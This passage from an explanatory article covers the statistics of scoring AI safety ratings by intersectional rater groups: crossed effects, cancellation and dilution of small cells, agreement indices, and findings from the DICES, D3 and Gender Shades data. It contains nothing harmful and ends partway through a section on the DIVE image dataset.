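# Scoring AI systems by intersectional rater groups when the groups are small

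## Rater groups, cells and the scores computed for them

Companies that build chatbots, image generators and the safety filters around them pay people, called raters or annotators, to judge whether the output is acceptable. Raters often disagree, and some of the disagreement is related to rater attributes, which are recorded characteristics such as gender, age and ethnicity. An evaluator can therefore use disaggregated scoring, which reports a separate score for each group of raters instead of one score for everybody. The groups may be broad, such as all women, or narrow, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. Scores for narrow groups can reveal failures that averaging over a broad group would hide, but they are less reliable because they come from few people, sometimes only a handful.

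### The table of ratings

Evaluators compute group scores from a table in which each row is an item (a chatbot's reply, a conversation, an image), each column is a rater, and each entry is that rater's judgement of that item. A separate list holds every rater's attributes. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) writes the table as *Y*, with *Y<sub>ij</sub>* for rater *j*'s judgement of item *i*. To score a group, the evaluator uses only the columns of raters who have the attributes that define it.

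Some of these tables are full, such as the one for DICES-350, a collection of chatbot conversations in *DICES Dataset* (2023). Every rater judged all 350 conversations, and 104 raters remain after the creators dropped 19 as unreliable. Other tables are mostly empty. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 raters for 1,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated image, and each rater saw about 50 pairs. Two groups can get different scores in a sparse table only because they saw different items, so the team distributed the pairs randomly among each group's raters.

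*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of 104 raters, 61 judged the conversation unsafe, 35 judged it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The difference between women and men was much smaller, at 61% and 55%.

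A majority vote would label that conversation unsafe and discard the disagreement. Whether this is a loss depends on what the ratings are for. Most projects need one label per item to train or grade a model, as *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out, while others study the disagreement itself. There is a reasonable case for studying it in safety ratings, because a vote treats all disagreements alike even though they call for different responses. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreement to raters misreading the task, a vague safety policy, or different views of what counts as harm. Better instructions can fix misreadings, and a vague policy can be redrafted. When raters' values differ, however, the result of a vote depends on which side has more raters. Some evaluations no longer use a majority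 label. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for systems that learn from disagreement, includes a track that scores each system against every annotator's own label.

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of this work, warn against inferring a person's judgements from their group membership. They cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time. A rater whose answers change from one occasion to the next adds noise to the group's score, and a small group has few other raters to average it out.

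### Cells and crossed effects

Take an invented safety filter as a running example. The filter has let 100 chatbot replies through, and every rater judges all 100. A rater's miss rate is the share of those replies that the rater judges unsafe, and a group's miss rate is the average over its raters. The average over everybody is 0.16, so the average rater finds 16 replies that the filter should have stopped. Raters within a cell, meaning raters alike on every attribute the evaluator has crossed, still differ from one another, with a standard deviation of 0.10. One person at 0.06 and another at 0.26 in the same cell would be nothing unusual. A corner of the table might look like this:

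| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Woman | Woman | Man |
| Ethnicity | Black | White | Black |
| Age | 18–27 | 44 or over | 28–43 |
| Reply 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Reply 2 | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Reply 3 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| … | … | … | … |
| Miss rate over 100 replies | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

A single-attribute group contains all raters who share one value of one attribute, such as all women or everyone aged 18 to 27. A cell contains the raters who share a value on every crossed attribute. The number of cells is the product of the number of values each attribute has, so it grows fast as attributes are added. Rastogi and colleagues used two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities, which makes ten single-attribute groups and thirty cells.

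A raw cell score uses only the cell's own ratings. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses *Z<sub>a</sub>* for the raw score of cell *a* and *μ<sub>a</sub>* for its true score, which is what the evaluator would get with unlimited data from people in that cell. The raw score is right on average but can be far from the true score when the cell is small, so some evaluators prefer shrinkage, which moves the raw score toward a value predicted from other raters.

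The simplest such prediction supposes that each attribute shifts the score by a fixed amount, whatever the other attributes are. For Black women in the invented example, this additive prediction is

*overall average + shift for women + shift for Black raters*,

where a group's shift is its own score minus the overall average. Suppose women have a miss rate of 0.18 and Black raters one of 0.20. The shifts are 0.02 and 0.04, and the additive prediction for Black women is 0.16 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.22. If their true miss rate is 0.27, the remaining 0.05 is the crossed effect, which statisticians call an interaction. It is the part of a cell's score that no amount of data on women in general and Black raters in general would reveal.

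Unequal cell sizes and the choice of baseline can both change that number. Simple subtraction works when the cells are equal in size. DICES-350 has 16 Black women and 7 Black men, so the average for Black raters leans toward the women, and the evaluator has to estimate all the shifts together by regression. Regression software also tends to measure shifts from a reference cell, such as White men, instead of from the average. With two attributes of two values each and equal cells, the interaction it prints is then four times the crossed effect as defined here.

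The crossed effect also depends on the scale on which shifts are added. Homan and colleagues use a plain linear equation but note that yes-or-no ratings may call for a link such as the logistic function, which makes the shifts add up in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of an "unsafe" verdict). For small shifts the choice hardly matters, and the prediction above only changes from 0.220 to 0.224. If women and Black raters both stood at 0.30, though, the prediction would be 0.44 on the plain scale and 0.49 in log-odds. A cell at 0.49 would then have a crossed effect on the plain scale but none in log-odds, so a report of a crossed effect needs to state its scale. This report keeps miss rates on the plain scale.

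### Severity, match and agreement

A score for a group can measure how severely the group rates, how well a model's or filter's verdicts match the group's, or how much the group's members agree with each other, and these three measures are easily confused.

Severity involves no model. When Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful they themselves found an image, a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, and a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When raters were asked how harmful others would find it, these probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53. A group with high severity may give high scores to serious and trivial harms alike. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) built separate measures of whether a group's scores rise with the seriousness of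 the violation, as judged by either trained raters following written guidelines or the rest of the crowd.

Match compares two sets of verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues compared two automated safety classifiers, and a panel of raters trained in safety policy, with their diverse pool of raters. They found that all of them often passed images the pool judged harmful, especially when the harm was bias. A miss rate also measures match, but only on the replies that the filter let through. In the invented example, the filter labeled all 100 replies "safe", so a cell's miss rate is the same as its severity on those replies. Verdicts on the replies that the filter blocked would help to separate the two. A group that calls more of everything unsafe has a high miss rate but also agrees with more of the blocks. A group whose standard for what is unsafe differs from the filter's may disagree with both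 what it passed and what it blocked.

Agreement compares a group's members only with one another. Prabhakaran and colleagues measure it mainly with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Two cells of 24 raters each could both have a miss rate of 0.16, with all the raters in the first flagging the same 16 replies and each rater in the second flagging 16 replies at random. Alpha would be 1 in the first cell and close to 0 in the second. A majority vote would mark 16 replies as unsafe in the first cell and almost certainly none in the second.

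In real data the three quantities are hard to separate. White men had the second-highest agreement of any cell of race and gender in DICES-350, with an alpha of 0.218, which Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute to their choosing "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. That looks like leniency at least as much as a shared outlook. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar overlap in about 220,000 ratings of offensive language. It examines when a language model picks the same label as a given rater. Gender and ethnicity, with allowance for differences between datasets, explained very little (a pseudo-*R*² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). The figure rose to 0.213 when the analysis added the label itself, how hard the text was to judge, how sensitive the rater was compared with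 others, and how closely the rater agreed with their own group. Models matched raters more often when the raters were more sensitive, and also when they agreed more with their group.

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, similarly report that algorithms that predict individual raters do better on people who tend to agree with others. So a model may match one group better than another just because that group's raters agree with each other more, or are about as strict as the model, and not because it reflects their values.

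### The worst-group score

An evaluator who has a score for every group often wants a single number to act on. One such number is the worst-group score, which is the score of the group that fares worst. For miss rates, this is the highest score, max *μ<sub>a</sub>* over all groups *a*. When the groups are cells, the group with this score is called the worst cell.

Omar and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to DICES-350. Their test asks whether a language model can replace one human on a panel of three raters without lowering the panel's agreement by more than a set margin. Four models passed when the panels came from the whole pool. When a model had to pass in each of 13 single-attribute groups separately, only Gemma-3-12B did, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Requiring a pass in every group sets a threshold on the worst-group score, which here measures agreement. The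 rule is also stricter because a model has thirteen chances to fail instead of one.

The definition refers to true scores, but an evaluator has only raw ones. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly because of noise, so the cell that looks worst may not actually be the worst.

### Where "intersectionality" comes from

Researchers who cross attributes usually call the result intersectional, a term that comes from law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) criticised the "single-axis framework" of American antidiscrimination law, under which a plaintiff could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination but had trouble claiming the two in combination.

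In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued over a seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a seniority-based layoff. The court considered sex alone and saw no discrimination, because General Motors had been hiring women for years, though those women were white. It refused to consider a combined claim of race and sex discrimination, fearing new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Crossing rater attributes multiplies groups in the same way, and can produce thirty cells.

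In *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, the court refused to let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees. This left her with statistics on Black women only, which the court then narrowed to those it considered qualified for the jobs. Promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have produced the expected number, and the court declined to infer anything from so small a shortfall. Crenshaw objected that the court had limited the plaintiff to data from her own cell, then found that cell too small to prove anything.

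Statistical work keeps one idea from the article, that what happens to a cell may not follow from what happens to each attribute on its own. Homan and colleagues express this as interactions between predictors. They also acknowledge that intersectionality is a critical theory about power, but the calculations leave most of that out. Crenshaw wanted to explain why courts, feminists and antiracist campaigners treated white women and Black men as the standard cases, and she wanted remedies that started from the most disadvantaged people. A crossed effect has no such focus, since it can be positive or negative and white men have one just as Black women do. Crenshaw noticed a legal counterpart to this, that a white man's claim of reverse discrimination also combines race and sex, yet courts did not seem to find it unusual. A cell with a crossed effect of zero can still be the worst in the table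 if two unfavourable shifts add up.

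## How single-attribute scores can hide a failing cell

A single-attribute score is an average over cells, so it can look acceptable even when one of those cells scores poorly. A high-scoring cell may offset the poor one, or the poor cell may be too small to change the average much. But often a cell scores poorly because both of its attributes are unfavourable, and the single-attribute scores already show that.

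### Cancellation

Take a second invented filter, with equal numbers of raters in each of four cells and these miss rates:

| | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Men | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Every single-attribute group has a miss rate of 0.20, so all the shifts are zero and the additive prediction is 0.20 for every cell. An evaluator who reported only those groups would find no differences at all, although Black women judge three times as many of the replies unsafe as White women do. In a two-by-two table with equal cells, the crossed effect for Black women is

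(Black women − White women − Black men + White men) / 4,

which here is (0.30 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.10.

Cancellation is complete only if opposite corners of the table match exactly, which rarely happens in real data, so partial cancellation is more plausible. *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) includes an example from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, in which a model seemed to have only a small racial bias until the analysis also included sex, which revealed a much larger one.

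### Dilution

Suppose a cell makes up a share *s* of a group. The rest of the group has a miss rate of *r*, and the cell has a miss rate of *r* + *d*. The group's miss rate is then

*s*(*r* + *d*) + (1 − *s*)*r* = *r* + *sd*,

so the cell moves the group's score by *s* times *d*. If Black women are 5% of the women and their miss rate is 40 points worse than that of other women, the score for women rises by 2 points. An evaluator could easily dismiss that, and it looks just the same as a filter that is 2 points worse for every woman.

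The same cell makes up a different share of each group it belongs to. If those Black women are also half of the Black raters, and Black men do no worse than anyone else, the score for Black raters rises by 20 points, which would be hard to overlook. The smallest single-attribute group that contains the cell therefore gives the best warning.

Crossing more attributes makes that warning even weaker. With two genders, three age bands, five ethnicities and cells of equal size, each cell is a fifteenth of its gender, a tenth of its age band and a sixth of its ethnicity. A cell that is 30 points worse than all the others raises the scores for its gender, age band and ethnicity by only 2, 3 and 5 points.

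*Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), a case study of government data, contains a real example of a hidden failure. People in the "Africa" category appeared to suffer very little bias in the single-attribute analysis, but they had the highest average error of any intersectional subgroup. Either cancellation or dilution could produce that result.

### Harms that add up

Audits often call a harm intersectional when a combination of attributes fares worse than each attribute alone. The attributes' separate effects can meet that standard just by adding up, without any crossed effect. In the running example, the additive prediction for Black women was 0.22, already higher than the 0.18 for women and the 0.20 for Black raters.

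Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measured how often the worse-than-either rule flags cells wrongly. They had language models fill in questionnaires as invented Indian personas, then used the answers to build synthetic datasets that kept each attribute's own effect but contained no interactions. The rule flagged an average of 66 of the 738 cells per dataset, all wrongly, because its accompanying significance test checked only whether identity had any effect. A test against the additive prediction wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 cells. On the real answers of 13 open models, the additive test flagged 3.0% of cells and the worse-than-either rule flagged 7.1%. Only about nine cells per model were flagged by both.

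That 3.0% leaves out the smallest cells because Rahul and colleagues tested only cells with at least 50 personas, which excluded 47 combinations of caste and class. When they changed the caste and class labels on otherwise identical personas, they found an interaction between the two in 12 of the 13 models.

The worse-than-either rule can also miss a crossed effect. Suppose women's miss rate is 0.05 below average and Black raters' is 0.06 above it. Adding these differences puts Black women 0.01 above average, and a crossed effect of 0.03 would put them 0.04 above. Their miss rate would still be lower than that of Black raters as a whole, so the rule would not flag them. This matters little to an evaluator looking for the worst cell, but it matters more to one who wants to know why groups differ.

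An additive harm is no less of a harm to the people in the cell, but it may need a different remedy, which is the main reason to identify it. Herlihy and colleagues suggest that the distinction can guide the collection of training data. If a model's errors for Black women do not go beyond the added effects of its errors for women and for Black people, more data on either group may help. If they do, the developer probably needs data on Black women in particular.

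### How much addition explains in *Gender Shades*

The best-known example of crossing attributes in AI concerns faces, not ratings. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of faces contained few darker-skinned women, so they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. These are the error rates, in percent, for the products as they stood in April and May 2017:

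| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| *Additive prediction for darker-skinned women* | 17.3 | 27.8 | 30.6 |

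The last row, which is not in the original table, gives a predicted rate for darker-skinned women, calculated as the rate for women plus the rate for people with darker skin minus the rate for everyone. The cells are not quite equal in size, but using regression to estimate the shifts for gender and skin type would lower these predictions by less than 2 points.

Addition thus accounts for between 81% and 88% of the error rate for darker-skinned women. That makes it tempting to conclude that the single-attribute scores had told nearly the whole story. But those scores were high largely because darker-skinned women were in them, as 48% of the women and 46% of the darker-skinned people. Suppose a product failed only darker-skinned women, at a rate of *d*, in a table of four equal cells. The error rate would be *d*/2 for women, *d*/2 for darker skin and *d*/4 for everyone, and the additive prediction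 would be

*d*/2 + *d*/2 − *d*/4 = 3*d*/4.

The additive prediction would appear to explain three quarters of a failure that occurred in only one cell. Microsoft's product showed this pattern on the South African photographs, making errors on 23.8% of darker-skinned women and on no one in the other three cells. The three-quarters share depends on the table being so small. In the table of thirty equal cells above, the additive prediction would capture only 8 of the failing cell's 30 extra points.

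Across all the photographs, Face++ comes closest to failing in only one cell. Skin type made almost no difference among men, but among women the error rate was 6.0% for lighter skin and 34.5% for darker skin. The additive prediction is 7.2% for darker-skinned men, ten times their actual rate, and −4.6% for lighter-skinned men, which is impossible. Someone with only the single-attribute scores would have worried rightly about darker-skinned women but needlessly about darker-skinned men.

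IBM's results are harder to classify because the crossed effect changes sign with the scale. In percentage points, the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 4 points higher than the additive prediction. In log-odds, adding the separate effects of gender and skin type to the rate for lighter-skinned men predicts an error rate of 78%, above the actual 34.7%. The sign change is weak evidence, since the 0.3% error rate for lighter-skinned men represents about one photograph out of 385.

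The same table shows how a benchmark with few darker-skinned women could have hidden the problem. They were only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark of the time. If Face++ had kept the same error rate for each cell on IJB-A, its error rate would have been 3.3% overall, 11.1% for women and 8.0% for people with darker skin. The rate for darker-skinned women would still have been 34.5%.

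### Fairness gerrymandering and the cost of checking every group

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a classifier that approves only Black men and White women. It approves half of each gender and half of each race, so it passes any check on gender or race alone, yet its approval rate in each cell is either 0% or 100%. They note that a developer can produce such a classifier deliberately or by accident.

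Their remedy is to check a very large class of groups at once. For each group, they multiply its share of the population by the gap between its rate and the overall rate, and require the product to stay below a tolerance. This is close to the dilution rule, and it too can miss a large gap in a small group. A group with 5% of the population and a 40-point gap scores 0.02, the same as a group with half the population and a 4-point gap. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that this weighting makes an extreme disparity more acceptable the smaller the minority affected. They propose comparing the cells' outcome rates as ratios, regardless of cell size.

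The objection is a good one, but Kearns and colleagues include the weighting because nobody can reliably estimate the rate of a very small group. They also point out that no one can demand fairness for every conceivable group, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong. An evaluator who drops the weights will catch small failing cells, but will also flag many that look bad only by chance.

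Checking every cell also soon becomes impractical, because *d* yes-or-no attributes produce 2<sup>*d*</sup> cells. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated group without checking them all is as hard as a problem called weak agnostic learning, which is finding a predictive rule when no rule fits perfectly. The problems are linked because membership of a group helps to predict who gets approved if the group's approval rate is far from the average, and a rule that predicts approval from the attributes picks out a group with an unusual approval rate. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find such a rule for every dataset, even when the rules are simple combinations such as "Black and female and over 44".

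*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proved that searching for unfairly treated groups remains hard even on bell-curved data, when groups are defined by whether a weighted sum of attributes passes a cutoff. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends hardness results to a narrower class of such groups, though it also notes much progress for lists of groups short enough to check one by one. These results concern the worst case, however. On a real dataset about crime in different communities, with 18 protected attributes, Kearns and colleagues searched for unfairly treated groups with ordinary regression and got useful results.

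Computing power is not a problem for an evaluator with three rater attributes. The table of thirty cells has only 71 possible groups, counting those that leave out one or two attributes, and a laptop can score them all almost instantly. The number of raters is a much tighter limit.

### What incident reports add

Records of past harm are another source of evidence on which combinations to cross. *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) analyses 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of alleged harms and near-harms involving AI. A language model with a structured rubric identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identity categories with 98% accuracy. Age and political identity came up about as often as race and gender. The study found harm amplified up to three times for certain intersectional groups,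 namely adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites.

The result is a good reason to look beyond race and gender when choosing attributes. Rastogi and colleagues, for instance, did not include class or political identity among the attributes they crossed in their pool of image raters. The result is much weaker evidence about the size of any crossed effect, because incident reports describe people whom AI harmed and leave out those who used the same systems without trouble. Nobody can use these reports to compute a cell's harm rate, or an additive prediction to compare it with.

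Reports also sample harms unevenly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, cautions that acute events suited to news coverage or lawsuits are more likely to be reported than harms that are private or build up slowly. If journalists were three times as likely to report a harm to a politician as the same harm to anyone else, politicians would appear three times as often without being at greater risk. Some effect of this kind is likely because the list includes political elites. Incident counts also depend on the database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which defines and collects them differently.

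### From people a system judges to people who judge it

Most of this evidence concerns the people a system is used on: those in the photographs, defendants, and victims of incidents. The same arithmetic applies to raters, because a group's miss rate is an average over people, just as an error rate is. Cancellation and dilution can therefore hide a cell of raters in the same way.

The explanation for a crossed effect in face classification does not carry over easily to safety filters. Face++ received a photograph of a darker-skinned woman and got her gender wrong, so the crossed effect arose in how the product handled her face. A safety filter receives a chatbot's reply and has no information about who will later rate it. If the filter's miss rate for Black women is higher than addition predicts, the reason is that they judged the same replies differently from other raters, perhaps because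 they recognise a slur or a stereotype that others overlook. More photographs of darker-skinned women might fix the problem in Face++, but for the filter someone has to decide whose judgements it should match.

Buolamwini and Gebru also measured errors against labels they treated as correct, but no such label exists for a reply whose safety is in dispute. A large intersectional effect in error rates is therefore little reason to expect a similarly large one in ratings.

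People who suffer harm may not be in the rater pool. The youngest age band in the running example starts at 18, so adolescent girls, who stand out in the incident reports, have no cell, and crossing attributes can't show what they think of a reply. For people who are in the pool, an evaluator can control each cell's share, which someone compiling an incident database can't do. Recruiting more raters from a small cell raises its *s*, so a failure there moves the single-attribute scores further.

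## What safety-rating studies found when they crossed attributes

Only a few datasets of safety ratings have enough raters to cross attributes. The main ones are DICES (chatbot conversations), D3 (social-media posts) and DIVE (generated images). In all three, crossing attributes revealed differences that single-attribute scores had hidden, but different intersectional groups stood out in each. Largely the same researchers, most of them at Google, did the analyses, so the results are not fully independent.

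### Opposite results for East Asian and South Asian women

Homan and colleagues analysed DICES-350 together with DICES-990, an earlier batch of 990 conversations. In each of the 1,340 conversations, a person was trying to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. The combined data contain 101,286 conversation-rater pairs from 252 raters in the United States and India. Each rater answered questions about particular kinds of harm. The rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if any answer was "unsafe", and otherwise "unsure" if any answer was "unsure".

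The team first dropped 31 raters as unreliable. One reason for flagging raters was that they disagreed with others unusually often, although someone then checked the flagged raters' response patterns by hand. Using disagreement this way is risky in a study of small groups because, if members of a small group really do see things differently, it could remove the raters whose answers would have shown that.

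The statistical model treats "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" as three steps on one scale. It supposes that a rater's concern about a conversation is a sum:

*concern = rater's own strictness + conversation's own severity + shifts for attributes + interactions + chance*.

The verdict is "safe" if the sum is below 1.11, "unsafe" if it is above 1.36, and "unsure" in between. The chance term follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a rater whose other terms are all zero says "unsafe" about 9% of the time. Homan and colleagues crossed ethnicity with gender, age, education and the phase in which the ratings were collected, but they did not cross gender with age.

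Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, published the coefficients. For a college-educated rater of average strictness and an average conversation in the first phase, they imply roughly these shares of "unsafe" verdicts:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 12% |
| East Asian | 9% | 3% |
| South Asian | 13% | 33% |

White women rated slightly more severely than White men, South Asian women much more severely than South Asian men, and East Asian women less severely than East Asian men. Without the interaction terms, the same coefficients would give 12% for East Asian women and 18% for South Asian women. An average over all Asian women would have hidden both results.

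The evidence is stronger for the East Asian result than for the South Asian one. The East Asian interaction term is −0.78 (95% interval −1.46 to −0.13), while the South Asian term is 0.50 (−0.07 to 1.08), an interval that just includes zero. For women in the other ethnic groups, the interaction terms are small and zero is well inside their intervals.

The meaning of the South Asian result is also less clear. Homan and colleagues report that the category contains 5 raters in the United States and 92 in India, although their demographics table lists only 46 in total. Ethnicity and country are therefore almost the same variable, and the interaction could just as well be between gender and country. South Asian women may also have lacked the cultural context for some of the conversations on which they differed most from other raters, so some of their "unsafe" ratings may reflect unfamiliarity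 with an American reference rather than a stricter standard.

The results and discussion sections seem to disagree about age. According to the results, older raters gave fewer "safe" verdicts, but according to the discussion, younger raters chose "unsafe" more often. The effect may be real, but an evaluator should check its direction in the data before relying on it.

### An estimate from ten raters

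Homan and colleagues report that education hardly mattered except among Indigenous raters. Indigenous raters with a high-school education or less were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the 95% interval is wide, from 0.79 to 15.71, and includes a likelihood somewhat below that of White raters. Under their model, the probability that the effect exists is 94%, which is suggestive. But the dataset has only ten Indigenous raters, and splitting them by education makes the groups even smaller.

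These ten people include American Indians, Alaska Natives, Indigenous Mexicans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Homan and colleagues grouped them to protect their privacy and to avoid dropping Indigenous views from the analysis, and they acknowledge that the category discounts large differences. They still present the education effect as a finding in their abstract. It would be better used as a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters.

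The same model produces coefficients for cells that contain nobody. Only one rater was nonbinary, yet the table lists seven interactions between an ethnic group and being nonbinary, so at least six of those combinations must be empty. Most of the seven estimates are close to zero, with intervals from about −3.2 to 3.2. These values come from the software's starting assumptions, because there are no ratings to change them. A reader who saw only the estimates might conclude that being nonbinary made no difference in any ethnic group.

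### The crossed model's small gain in prediction

Despite the large differences between cells, a model that includes interactions predicted ratings only slightly better than one that only adds up separate effects. Homan and colleagues compared the models by removing one rating at a time and taking the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the missing rating. The sum over all ratings, called the expected log predictive density, was −47,374 for the additive model and −47,349 for the model with interactions, where a higher number is better. On average, the difference raises the probability given to the missing rating by roughly 0.03%. Both models explained the same share of the variance, 0.604, when the rater and conversation terms were included.

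This comparison was almost bound to show little benefit from crossing, even if crossing is useful. When the model predicts a missing rating, it still has hundreds of other ratings by the same person, which show how strict she is. Adding that she is an East Asian woman barely improves the prediction. A better test of crossing would remove all of a rater's ratings at once, so that the model has to predict them from her attributes.

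The variance explained without the rater and conversation terms is more informative, and it rose from 0.281 in the additive model to 0.297 in the crossed one. This gain is still small, and some of it may not come from crossing rater attributes, because the crossed model also lets ethnicity interact with the phase of collection. Several of those interaction terms are among the largest and clearest in the table.

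The comparison also included a model with no demographics, which scored −56,412, more than 9,000 points below the additive model. This gap probably overstates how useful demographics are, because attributes should not improve this kind of prediction so much when every rater already has a strictness term. Forty-four raters did not report their ethnicity. If the software left their ratings out of the models that use ethnicity, those models' scores were sums of fewer negative terms, which would raise them.

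Homan and colleagues accept that the two models predict about equally well, but they defend the crossed model as a more nuanced account of how attributes combine. Their defense is reasonable if the aim is to describe groups, as it is for an evaluator who reports a score for each intersectional group.

### The group association index

Prabhakaran and colleagues looked at agreement instead of severity. They wanted to know whether the members of a group agree more with one another than with everybody else, which they measure with the group association index:

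index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and all other raters.

The numerator is usually Krippendorff's alpha. The denominator is a similar measure, cross-replication reliability, that only compares group members with outsiders. An index of 1 means that membership makes no difference. An index above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders, and an index below 1 means the reverse.

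Small groups can have a high or low index by luck, so the team used a permutation test. The test shuffles the list of attributes among the raters but leaves each rater's verdicts alone, so the nine people labelled "White men" become nine random raters. It then calculates their index and repeats the process many times. If few of the random groups have an index as extreme as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. The test suits this kind of data because it keeps all of a rater's verdicts together, whereas many standard tests would treat them as independent.

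However, it is somewhat lenient. The published formula counts only random groups that are more extreme than the real group in the same direction. A group with no real pattern therefore has about a 10% chance of falling below the usual 0.05 threshold, instead of 5%, because it can do so at either end.

### Chatbot conversations again, and offensive posts

In DICES-350, neither men (with an index of 1.07) nor women (0.92) had a significant result. Age made no significant difference either, and among the ethnic groups only Latinx raters stood out, at 1.14. When Prabhakaran and colleagues crossed gender with ethnicity, White men had an index of 1.262 and Asian women 0.540. White women were also low, while Latinx and Black women were moderately high.

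Only the result for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. There were nine White men and nine Asian women. Multiracial women had the most extreme value in the table, 0.31, but it was not significant even before correction. That group had four raters, and random groups of that size often produce values just as extreme.

White raters as a whole had an unremarkable index of 0.91, although the index was high for White men and low for White women. This resembles how high and low miss rates cancel when groups are combined, but agreement does not average in the same way, because the agreement among all White raters also depends on how well White women agree with White men, which neither group's own score measures.

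The choice of agreement measure can reverse a result. White raters agreed with one another slightly less than random groups did when measured by Krippendorff's alpha, but significantly more when measured by the average share of raters who chose the most popular verdict. Alpha discounts the agreement expected by chance, which was high among White men because they chose "safe" so often.

Prabhakaran and colleagues rank attributes by the highest index among their groups. Gender crossed with ethnicity came first at 1.26, followed by ethnicity at 1.14, gender at 1.07 and age at 1.05. They concluded that recruiters should prioritise diversity of ethnicity and gender, and that age may matter less. The ranking is biased towards crossed attributes, because the highest of ten noisy values from small cells will usually exceed the higher of two from large groups. The advice about age is also doubtful.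 Gender looked unimportant too until the team crossed it with ethnicity, and some cells were too small for them to do the same with age.

The analysis of D3 crossed age with region, using 4,309 raters from 21 countries who judged how offensive 4,554 social-media posts were. Raters over 50 had an index of 0.999, and raters from the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) had 1.002, both unremarkable. Yet Sinosphere raters over 50 had an index of 2.225, the highest in the study, and it remained significant after correction. Raters aged 30 to 50 in the same region had one of the lowest, at 0.405.

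Older Sinosphere raters had an index of 2.225 because they agreed so little with everyone else. Their agreement with outsiders was only 0.061, compared with about 0.11 for most groups in D3. Their agreement with one another was 0.137, which is ordinary for this dataset and below the 0.143 for North Americans. If their agreement with outsiders had been 0.11, their index would have been about 1.25.

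Dividing by a small number also makes the index unstable. If the true agreement with outsiders were 0.02 higher or lower than measured, the index would be 1.7 or 3.3. For White men in DICES-350, whose agreement with outsiders was 0.173, the same error would move the index only to 1.13 or 1.42. An evaluator should therefore report the numerator and denominator with the index. Readers can then tell a group with a shared view from one that merely disagrees with everyone else, which calls for different follow-up.

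### Generated images and younger Black raters

The rater groups in DICES-350 ended up uneven, with 16 Black women but only 4 multiracial women. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues recruited separately for each of the 30 intersectional groups, aiming for 23 to 25 people per group. They chose images that trained raters had disagreed on, so DIVE shows how groups differ on hard cases and would overstate the differences on ordinary output.

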